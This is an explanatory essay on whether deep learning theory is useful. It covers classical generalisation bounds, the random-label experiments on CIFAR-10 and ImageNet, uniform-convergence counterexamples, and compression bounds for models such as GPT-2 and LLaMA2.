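# Whether deep learning will soon have useful mathematical foundations

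## What counts as a useful theory of deep learning

Deep learning is the technique behind most current artificial intelligence, from chatbots to image generators. Engineers choose a flexible mathematical function, called a neural network, and a computer adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. The results are often superb but poorly understood. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. Ye (2026) concedes in the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* that for much of the past fifteen years theoretical understanding "has lagged far behind practical advances".

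This is strange, because nothing about training is hidden. Geologists and neuroscientists have to infer the laws of the systems they study, but someone who trains a network writes the governing equation and can record every number in the network at every step. According to Simon and colleagues, the difficulty is that billions of numbers interact in nonlinear ways and nobody has a good mathematical description of the data.

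Researchers disagree about whether a mathematical theory will arrive soon enough to change how people build networks, as Simon and colleagues forecast. They also disagree about whether noise, meaning the random error and missing information in the problems people give to networks, rules such a theory out, as one sceptical argument holds.

### Training and generalisation

A network takes in a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns a number, such as a score for "this is a cat". The simplest kind in Ye's textbook has this form:

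f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Each term is one artificial neuron. It multiplies the inputs by its own weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ, for instance an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by a further weight a and adds them up. A deep network stacks several layers of neurons, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The number of neurons in a layer is its width. All the adjustable numbers together are the parameters, or loosely the weights, usually written θ.

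Training needs a measure of failure. The loss, L(θ), is a single number that averages, over all the training examples, how far the network's output falls from the right answer. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, again and again:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here t is the step number and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation than using all of them. They call this method stochastic gradient descent.

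A toy case shows why the learning rate matters. Suppose the network has one weight w, its output is w times its input, and the only training example has input 1 and correct output 3. With squared error, the loss is (w − 3)² and the gradient is 2(w − 3). Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.6, the second to 1.08, and later steps approach 3. With a learning rate of 1, w alternates between 0 and 6 forever. Above 1, each step overshoots by more than the last. The safe range is easy to work out by hand in this case, but for a network with billions of weights, engineers mostly try several values and keep the best. The learning rate and the network's width are both hyperparameters, which are settings that someone chooses before training starts.

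Engineers already have the answers to the training examples, so a low loss on them is useful only as a way to get accurate answers on new examples. Training error is the average error on the examples used to fit the network, and test error is the average error on new examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A classifier that gets 2% of its training photographs wrong and 9% of new ones has a gap of seven percentage points.

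Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, breaks the test error into parts that theorists can study one at a time. Approximation concerns whether any network of the chosen design does well on the task. Optimisation concerns whether training finds a network that fits the examples about as well as that good one. Generalisation concerns the gap between a network's error on the training examples and its error on new ones. The division is convenient, but Telgarsky points out that theorists who reach discouraging results tend to assume the worst about one part and then work out the damage to the others. For example, a network flexible enough to approximate almost anything seems bound to do badly on new data if one also assumes that training will pick the worst function it can express.

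Statisticians have long worried that flexible models will overfit, meaning that they memorise their training examples without learning anything that helps with new ones. Overparameterised models, which have more adjustable parameters than training examples, are flexible enough to do this. Yet Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, writes that overparameterised networks generalise "shockingly well" and counts this among the main puzzles for theory. Current language models may not be overparameterised. Simon and colleagues describe systems with hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens (words or pieces of words), so if each token counts as an example, the examples outnumber the parameters. An explanation of why overparameterised networks generalise may therefore not explain the largest models.

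### Guarantees, averages and empirical laws

People who ask for "mathematical foundations" can mean quite different things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from running them together.

Some want worst-case theory, whose guarantees hold for every problem in a stated class. Sorting is the standard example of its success. MergeSort puts any list of n items in order in time proportional to n log n. The simpler InsertionSort is faster on a list that is already sorted, but on a bad list it takes time proportional to n². For a million items, that means roughly a trillion steps, compared with roughly twenty million for MergeSort. Roughgarden notes that the great merit of such a guarantee is that users need not know anything about which inputs they will meet. The counterpart in machine learning is a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits the generalisation gap, usually with a stated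 probability.

Average-case theory predicts typical behaviour under stated assumptions about the data and the training, instead of guaranteeing a result for every problem. The simplex method illustrates both the advantages and the drawbacks of this approach. This algorithm from the 1940s solves linear programming problems, which involve finding the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of linear constraints. It routinely handles millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed artificial problems on which its running time grows exponentially, so its worst-case performance is terrible. Theorists then proved that it takes only a polynomial number of steps on random linear programs, which is much closer to what users see.

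But real linear programs do not look random. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) observe that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical problems are non-zero. Smoothed analysis, a well-known compromise, lets an adversary pick the problem and then perturbs it slightly at random, which makes every entry non-zero. Its theorems are correct, but they assume problems unlike the ones that need explaining. Bach and colleagues instead read solver code and manuals and interviewed developers, based their assumptions on what they found, and only then proved a polynomial running time. Theorists of deep learning can also choose whether to base their assumptions on what practitioners do.

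Then there are empirical laws, which are regularities that people have measured but cannot yet derive. The best known in deep learning are the scaling laws. The test loss of a family of networks falls smoothly, following a power law, as computing power, data and network size grow, so each doubling of computing power cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage. Nobody can reliably calculate in advance how steep the curve will be for realistic networks and data. Simon and colleagues treat such laws as an encouraging sign and cite those of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which were also found before anyone could explain them.

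*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) labels statements as theorems, proof sketches, empirical laws or open research programmes. This caution is sensible, since a rigorous result can easily be uninformative. Zhao notes that a valid bound can still be numerically loose.

### Three tests of usefulness

Whether a piece of theory is true is therefore only part of the matter. Three further tests bear on whether it is useful:

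1. **Prediction.** Does the theory give a number before anyone has measured it?
2. **Decision.** Does it change something that someone does, such as the learning rate they choose, the algorithm they invent or the system they decline to release?
3. **Large models.** Does it hold for the large networks that companies now train, or only for small and simplified ones?

Water flowing through a pipe illustrates the differences. An engineer choosing a pump needs to know how much pressure the water will lose along the pipe. The Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion are two centuries old. For slow, orderly flow they have an exact solution, the Hagen–Poiseuille law, which predicts the pressure loss very well. Whether a flow is orderly depends on its Reynolds number, which is the speed times the pipe's diameter times the fluid's density, divided by its viscosity. The flow stays orderly below about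 2,300 and is usually turbulent above about 4,000.

In an ordinary case, water moves at one metre per second through a steel pipe ten centimetres across, and the Reynolds number is about 100,000. The Hagen–Poiseuille law would give a pressure loss of about 320 pascals over a hundred metres, but the true loss is nearer 10,000 pascals, about thirty times as much. So the law passes the prediction test where it applies but fails the analogue of the large-model test, because it does not apply to the pipes that matter to engineers.

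Engineers calculate turbulent friction in pipes with a formula by Colebrook, who interpolated measurements that Nikuradse made in the 1930s in pipes roughened with sand grains. *200 Years of the Navier-Stokes Equation* (2024) calls it the accepted design formula for turbulent friction. Moody turned it into a chart in 1944, which *A note on the Moody diagram* (de Souza Mendes, 2023) describes as a routine tool for engineers worldwide. The formula meets every test of usefulness, since it predicts the friction in a pipe that nobody has built yet, engineers use it to choose which pump to buy, and it holds for the pipes in service. But it does not explain the friction. Seventy years after Nikuradse's experiments, Gioia and Chakraborty wrote in *Turbulent Friction in Rough Pipes and the Energy Spectrum* that the data "continue to defy theory".

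At the other extreme, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents settled the most famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, with a computer-checked proof that their solutions can "blow up" in three dimensions. The result is a mathematical landmark, but it gives the pipe engineer no new number to use and no reason to choose a different pump.

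The decision test needs a qualification, because theory can change a decision for the worse. The ellipsoid method was the first linear-programming algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee, but it is far slower in practice than the simplex method, so a user who ranked the two by their guarantees would pick the slower one. Smoothed analysis has a similar flaw. Its guarantees get stronger as the numbers in the problem get noisier, but Bach and colleagues report that the makers of linear-programming software advise users to enter those numbers as precisely as they can.

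In deep learning itself, much admired work fails the large-model test. One example is double descent. As a network gains parameters, its test error can fall, then rise as the classical account of overfitting suggests, then unexpectedly fall again. The discovery prompted a large literature. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, reply that the effect should disappear under ordinary precautions against overfitting, and that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. More broadly, they argue that two equally accurate explanations can differ in usefulness. They do not recommend abandoning research on such oddities, because it has had useful by-products. Research on grokking, in which a small network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, led one group to find a numerical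 fault in a standard component of networks and develop a more stable replacement.

### Who would use a theory

The engineers who train networks are the most obvious users of such a theory. Large training runs are expensive, and a theory that gave the right learning rate for a big network from experiments on small ones would save them money immediately. An empirical law is enough for them, as it is for pipe engineers, provided that it keeps working at the next size up. That is a serious condition, because nobody will yet have checked the law on a network that large.

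Scientists want the explanation that Colebrook's formula lacks. Simon and colleagues compare the present moment to the age of steam, when engines that already worked prompted the development of thermodynamics, which later explained much besides engines. They hope that a theory of artificial networks might also help explain biological intelligence. A simplified model that no company would ever train can be very useful for this purpose if it isolates the right mechanism. The large-model test is a poor measure of such a model's value at an early stage.

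People who want assurance that a system is safe have the hardest demand to meet. According to Bach and colleagues, even users of the simplex method, which has performed well for decades, may fear that it will slow down in some new application and want a guarantee that it won't. A regulator or a hospital has more at stake than a long wait. They care about the rare input on which a network fails badly, and an accurate prediction of the network's average error does little to rule out such failures. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety among the goals of the theory they foresee, but they also say it favours accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. Their case for its value to safety is mostly that people cannot easily regulate a technology they cannot describe. That is a good reason to want the theory, but a clear description of a system does not guarantee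 what it will do.

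## The random-label experiment and the failure of classical generalisation bounds

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical framework for machine learning, makes the worry about overfitting precise. A search through enough models will eventually find one that fits the training examples by luck. The theory therefore uses the size of the model class, the set of models that training could have picked, to put an upper limit on the generalisation gap. When the class is small and the examples are many, a good fit is unlikely to be a fluke. The framework also assumes that training examples and new ones are drawn independently from the same source, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

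### Counting the candidates

Suppose somebody fixes a single classifier before looking at any data. Its training error on n examples is then an average of n independent outcomes, each right or wrong, much like the share of heads in n coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits how often the training error flatters the classifier by more than ε:

P(test error − training error > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

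Training chooses its classifier after looking at the data, so the inequality does not apply to the winner. The usual remedy is to make sure that no classifier in the class H looks much better than it is. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. With |H| classifiers in the class, this gives:

P(some classifier in H has a gap above ε) ≤ |H| e^(−2nε²)

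Now set the right-hand side equal to δ, the probability of failure that one is willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Theorists call this method of proof uniform convergence. It bounds the gap for every model in the class at once, so the bound holds for whichever model training produces. With a thousand classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it gives a useful guarantee that the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points.

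The bound is much weaker for neural networks. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 training examples, the bound is about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information about the gap, and theorists call it vacuous. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with the same examples would require a class whose members can each be identified with about 1,440 bits, enough to store 45 weights. Keeping the same network would require about 1.1 billion examples.

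Counting is crude because many settings of the weights give the same classifier. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is instead the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three well-placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For two-way classification, uniform convergence holds for every possible source of data exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and the bound on the gap is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to the VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable parameter and an infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, though, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights, so the bound is of little use when weights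 outnumber examples.

Rademacher complexity uses the actual training inputs. Replace each label with the result of a coin toss, σᵢ = +1 or −1, find the classifier in the class that matches the tosses best, and average over many rounds of tossing:

R = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

A class with one member scores 0, because it matches coin tosses only half the time on average. A class that can match any sequence of tosses scores 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

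Engineers seldom used these bounds to design anything, because they were too loose. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the bounds served to justify the habits of keeping the model class small and accepting a somewhat worse fit to the training data to get a simpler class.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran something very close to the coin-tossing procedure on real networks. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, in ten classes such as cats and ships. They replaced every label with a random one and trained several standard networks without changing any hyperparameter. They also trained on the true labels, with and without regularisation, which means techniques that discourage overfitting. The techniques were weight decay, which penalises large weights, and,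 for the first two networks, random cropping of the images.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, regularised | Test accuracy, true labels, unregularised | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% |
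| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% |

All four networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The networks could also memorise images made of random pixels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random.

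On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. It still fitted 91.18% with weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training). With the true labels, removing all regularisation cut the network's test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, a big loss but still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Regularisation therefore helped these networks generalise, but it was not the main reason they did.

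Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

The unregularised Inception network had a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points with the true labels and about 90 with the random ones, although the architecture, images, number of examples and training method were the same. A bound that depends only on those things must give the same number in both cases, and that number must be at least about 90 percentage points to be valid for the random labels. This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations of the smaller gap. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much replacing a single training example can change the loss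 in the worst case, because it depends only on the training method and not on the labels.

The part of the class that gradient descent can reach is also large, since the same procedure found networks that fit arbitrary labels. Measuring only that part, rather than the whole class, therefore does not solve the problem. The experiment does not rule out a measure that depends on the labels or on the particular network that training produced. It also does not refute any theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical results guarantee good generalisation for small classes and do not imply that large ones generalise badly. The experiment showed that the networks do not meet the small-class condition, so these results cannot explain why they generalise.

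### Bounds that use the trained network

After 2016 theorists put properties of the trained network into their bounds. One such property is the margin, the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the best score for a wrong one. Another is the size of the weights, for which there are several measures called norms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, two well-known bounds, by Bartlett and colleagues and by Neyshabur and colleagues, have the form

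gap ≲ (B L √h / (γ√n)) × ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖…‖W_L‖ × (distance moved in training)

Here B is the largest input size, L the number of layers, h the width and γ the margin. Each ‖W‖ is the most that one layer's weights can stretch its input, and the last factor is a scaled measure of how far the weights have moved from their starting values. It is sensible to base a bound on these quantities, because a network with modest weights and wide margins cannot change its answer abruptly between nearby inputs. Memorising random labels ought to take larger weights and so give a larger bound.

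Zhang and colleagues had already found a reason for caution. When they fitted a simple linear-type model to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images raised the norm to 390 but lowered the error to 0.6%.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the two bounds can increase with more training data even as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with different numbers of examples, n, always stopping when the network classified 99% of them correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), while the product of the layers' norms grew about as fast as n and the two bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Going from 128 examples to 32,768 therefore cut the test error by a factor of about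 11 and multiplied the bounds by at least 40. This is a worse problem than being too large by a constant factor, because a bound with only that flaw can still show what reduces test error.

The result depends on the training settings. Nagarajan and Kolter used one example per step of gradient descent, and they report that the bounds behave better with larger batches. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks and reported both promising measures and surprising failures. The follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), tested 24 measures, most of which correctly predicted the effect of changing the amount of training data. But each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

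Stability bounds do not require every model in a class to behave well. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) made them much stronger. Suppose that replacing one of 50,000 examples never changes the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.0045. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound on the gap is about 1, which is useless, and the newer one is about 0.07. This condition is hard for deep networks to meet. A network that memorises a random label will change its answer completely if that label changes, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that networks trained for many passes over the data are not uniformly stable. More recent work measures stability on the actual data and combines it with the geometry of the weights' path during training. In the experiments of *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*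 (2025), the estimated bounds were close to ten times the true worst-case gap, but mostly stayed below 100%.

### A linear example

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was the problem, and they showed this with only a linear classifier and a single step of gradient descent.

1. **Data.** Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input in two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it gives away the label. The noise part consists of D independent Gaussian random numbers, each with variance 32/D, where D is far larger than n. Its squared length is therefore close to 32.
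2. **Training.** The weights start at zero and take one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. They end up as the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights are 2nu, and the noise weights are a superposition of the noise in every training example.
3. **New examples.** The signal pushes the output towards the correct label by 2nu · 2u = 4. The noise in a new example has nothing to do with the memorised noise, so it adds only a small random number. If D is 1,000 times n, this number has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier errs on about 4 new examples in 100,000.
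4. **Training examples.** Here the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32 to the signal's 4. Training error is zero.
5. **The flipped sample.** Take the training set and reverse the sign of all its noise, leaving signals and labels alone. The memorised noise now contributes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped sample is as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound can ignore an unlucky fraction δ of samples, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier in the class. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, for δ up to 1/4, at least one sample and its flipped version always remain. The classifier trained on that sample has a test error of at most some tiny ε but an error of 1 on the flipped version. The bound must be at least as large as the difference between these errors,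 so it is at least 1 − ε.

Making the class smaller does not help in this example, because it already contains only classifiers that gradient descent outputs, and every one of them has a test error below ε. Theorists had hoped that restricting the class in this way would make uniform convergence work, because it accounts for implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

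A more realistic experiment gave the same result. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden neurons to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them, even with some 60,000 training points. They conjecture that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but full of tiny bulges around the training points. New points rarely land in a bulge, so the bulges do little harm to accuracy even though they ruin the bound.

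### What escapes the construction

Users worry that a model with low training error will do badly on new data, but this classifier does well on new data and badly on a peculiar sample. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far test error can exceed training error, would not have to cover that case. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this but know of no easy way to make existing tools purely one-sided. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a random mixture of models and are usually stated in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their example. They leave open the possibility that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay, and note that some bounds on compressed or otherwise modified networks are already non-vacuous.

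Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, offer the most direct reply. They apply uniform convergence to a better-behaved stand-in for the trained model, which they call a surrogate. The gap of the trained model then splits exactly into three parts, on average:

gap of model = (test error of model − test error of surrogate) + (gap of surrogate) + (training error of surrogate − training error of model)

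Uniform convergence controls the middle part, and the rest needs other arguments. For linear regression with more features than examples, the surrogate is the solution fitted to the same data without the random error in the labels. For a problem modelled on the Nagarajan–Kolter construction, discarding a few bits of information about the training set is enough to produce a surrogate with a vanishing gap.

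This is a good answer to the claim that uniform convergence can contribute nothing, but it is less help with a trained image classifier. Nobody can remove the label noise from real data without already knowing the right labels, so this kind of surrogate is useful in a proof but does not give a bound that an engineer can compute. Nagarajan and Kolter had also considered deleting the noise weights from their linear classifier. They agreed that the simplified classifier has a good bound, but objected that this does not fully explain why the original generalises.

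Some critics would abandon the whole approach. Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, calls uniform convergence the wrong approach and VC dimension and Rademacher complexity the wrong measures. The two experiments refuted one explanation, that networks generalise because their model class is small, but the mathematics remains correct and still works well for small classes. The common claim that the experiments "killed" classical theory is therefore too strong. It also suggests that something better has replaced the theory, which is doubtful. Many theorists now say that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem linking an individual function's simplicity to good generalisation, as the old theorems do for the size of a class. In their view, the new accounts assume without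 defence that simpler functions suit the data.

### When a tight bound can exist

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that no bound in a large family can be tight, meaning close to the true test error, for all training algorithms and all sources of data. The bounds in this family use only the training set and the trained model.

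Suppose that the model class can label some set of d points in every possible way, and that training uses d/2 of them and produces a model that fits them all. If the algorithm happened to favour the true labelling, the test error is 0. If it instead chose arbitrarily among all the labellings that fit, the model is wrong on about half of the unseen points, and its test error is at least about 1/4. The training set and the model can look identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only these must be off by about 1/8 or more in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that any such formula fails on roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and data that they consider.

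Letting the bound depend on the algorithm helps only partly. A parity function counts the 1s in certain positions of a string of bits and equals 1 when the count is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. Suppose a learner favours some of these functions and outputs a favoured one whenever it fits the data. Its test error is 0 if that function is the true one, but 1/2 if the true one is another parity function that agrees with it on the training examples. Gastpar and colleagues proved that when there are too few examples to tell these cases apart, every estimate of the test error is off by at least 1/4 with a probability of at least 14%. So even if a learner does well on some problems, no estimate can reliably identify when it is doing well.

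How much this matters for real networks is debatable, as the researchers themselves say. Photographs are unlike parity functions, and an engineer needs a bound that is tight for one network on one kind of data, which the theorems do not rule out. The researchers advise anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised networks to state which data or algorithms it is meant for.

Later work has asked which assumptions are enough for a tight bound. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that one exists when an algorithm is sufficiently stable, meaning that removing a batch of examples barely changes its loss. Certain unstable algorithms have no tight bound. One of their impossibility results applies to any class of large VC dimension d, but only when the number of examples is at most √d/10. For a VC dimension of a million, that means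 at most 100 examples, far fewer than are normally used. They list the range between √d and d examples as an open question.

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor's test error can sometimes be estimated accurately from its training data even when it has memorised that data perfectly. The predictor consists of a simple base classifier and a list of memorised exceptions, so its training error is always zero and therefore uninformative. But one can estimate the test error by counting the training examples that the base classifier gets wrong and that occur only once in the sample, then dividing by the sample size. If there are 3,000 such examples among 50,000, the estimate is 6%. Feldman and colleagues proved that this estimate is accurate when the base classifier comes from a class of small VC dimension,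 even though the complete predictor can memorise anything. The method requires knowing which part of the predictor is the base and which part is the list. Nobody knows how to divide a trained neural network in this way, although the boundaries that Nagarajan and Kolter describe suggest that such a division may exist.

### The three tests

The classical bounds predict poorly. For a network of a million weights, they give a bound of 15 in advance, but Zhang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.14 on a network of similar size. Bounds that use the trained network can be closer, but some get the direction of change wrong. In a comment on Hoogland's essay, Ege Erdil complained that theories of deep learning had mostly rationalised properties people had already observed. That is true of most of the bounds here. The impossibility theorems are more informative because they show in advance that certain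 searches will fail.

Generalisation theory has helped with practical decisions more than its critics allow, because its simplest theorem, the finite-class bound, remains useful for test sets. An engineer who trains a thousand networks and compares them on 10,000 fresh images is choosing from a class of a thousand, however many weights each network has. The bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the winner's true error is at most 2.2 percentage points above its measured error, provided that nobody used those images to build the networks. Gastpar and colleagues rightly say that such a measurement gives little insight into why a network generalises, but the engineer does not need that insight to choose between networks. The more elaborate bounds have no comparable everyday use.

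The impossibility theorems concern learners with too few examples to determine the answer, so they may not apply to language models with more training tokens than weights. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights trained on ten trillion tokens, the finite-class formula would limit the gap between training and test error rates in next-token prediction to about 0.24 if each token counted as an independent example. That bound is loose but no longer vacuous. However, the tokens in a document are far from independent, so the theorem does not apply as it stands.

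## Compression bounds for large language models

The finite-class bound fails for neural networks because it depends on the number of models that training could have produced. A closely related bound depends instead on how briefly the trained model can be described. Theorists have used it to obtain non-vacuous guarantees for language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### From the size of a class to the length of a description

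The proof of the finite-class bound divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, equally among all the models. The shares need not be equal. Suppose that somebody gives each model h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, and that the weights add up to at most 1. This set of weights is the prior. Now let model h have the share δP(h). Setting Hoeffding's limit for a single model, e^(−2nε²), equal to that share and solving for ε as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

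gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If all the weights equal 1/|H|, this reduces to the finite-class bound. Otherwise, models with larger weights get tighter bounds and the rest get looser ones. The class can also be infinite.

A file format in which no complete file is the beginning of another provides a convenient prior. If L(h) is the length in bits of the file for model h, the weights P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) is L(h) ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, summarizes the method as training a network by any means, noting its training error, compressing it, and putting the file size into the formula with a small correction.

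With 50,000 training examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 still requires a description of about 1,440 bits, but now only the trained network has to be that short. The bound can also be smaller for true labels than for random ones, unlike bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. Anyone with the CIFAR-10 training images can recover their random labels by running a network that fits them all. There are 50,000 labels with ten possible values each, so the network's file will almost always need at least 166,000 bits. That makes the bound at least 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that can only guess on new images. A network trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description.

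### Random models

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to random models (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The user draws a fresh model from a probability distribution Q for each prediction. Q may depend on the training data, but the prior P may not. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. A common version is

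gap ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1))

where the gap is now an average over Q.

Suppose there are 1,024 models with equal prior weight, so naming one takes 10 bits. If 64 of them fit the data equally well and Q picks among those at random, the divergence is ln(1024/64), or 4 bits. The other 6 bits would specify which of the 64 to use, which doesn't affect the training error. Similarly, a network whose weights can all shift a little without raising the training error needs a less precise description than one whose weights must be exact.

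*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first meaningful bounds on test error for networks with far more weights than training examples. Earlier bounds for such networks had exceeded 100%. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on a two-class version of the MNIST digits, then replaced each weight with a bell curve and adjusted the centres and widths by gradient descent on the bound itself. The resulting bounds were between 16% and 22%, which was loose compared with the bound of about 3% from held-out data. Wilson reports that by 2022 a compression bound limited the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%.

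### Documents as data points

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so any bound above that is vacuous.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had to deal with three difficulties:

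- **Unbounded loss.** A model that gives the true token a probability near zero can have an enormous loss, and Hoeffding's inequality needs a limit. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of even guessing. With α = 0.1, no token can cost more than about 19 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss.
- **Dependence.** The tokens in a document depend on one another, so they counted each whole document as one example.
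- **Size.** Counting documents leaves relatively few examples, so the file has to be tiny. They trained GPT-2 from scratch but let its weights move only in directions that a random seed had fixed in advance. The file then needs to contain only a short list of numbers saying how far to move in each direction.

For the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the compressed model had a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 70.76 for the same architecture trained in the ordinary way. But the ordinary model was far better, with a measured loss on new text of 4.35 bits per token against 10.53 for the compressed one. The compressed model's bound was valid, but the model was too poor to be useful. A sample of its writing begins "th he the startedt at its".

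### Tokens as data points

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues made the compression much less severe by counting tokens instead of documents in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). For each token, their proof subtracts the model's actual loss from its expected loss given the preceding text. Given that text, the difference is zero on average, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. A running sum of such differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits it much as Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent outcomes. The generalization bound therefore keeps its form, with n now the number of tokens.

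This allowed them to take Meta's LLaMA2 models as published and compress them only by quantisation, which means storing each weight in a few bits. They computed these bounds, in bits per token, on a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
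| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |
| Even guessing | 14.97 | 14.97 | 14.97 |

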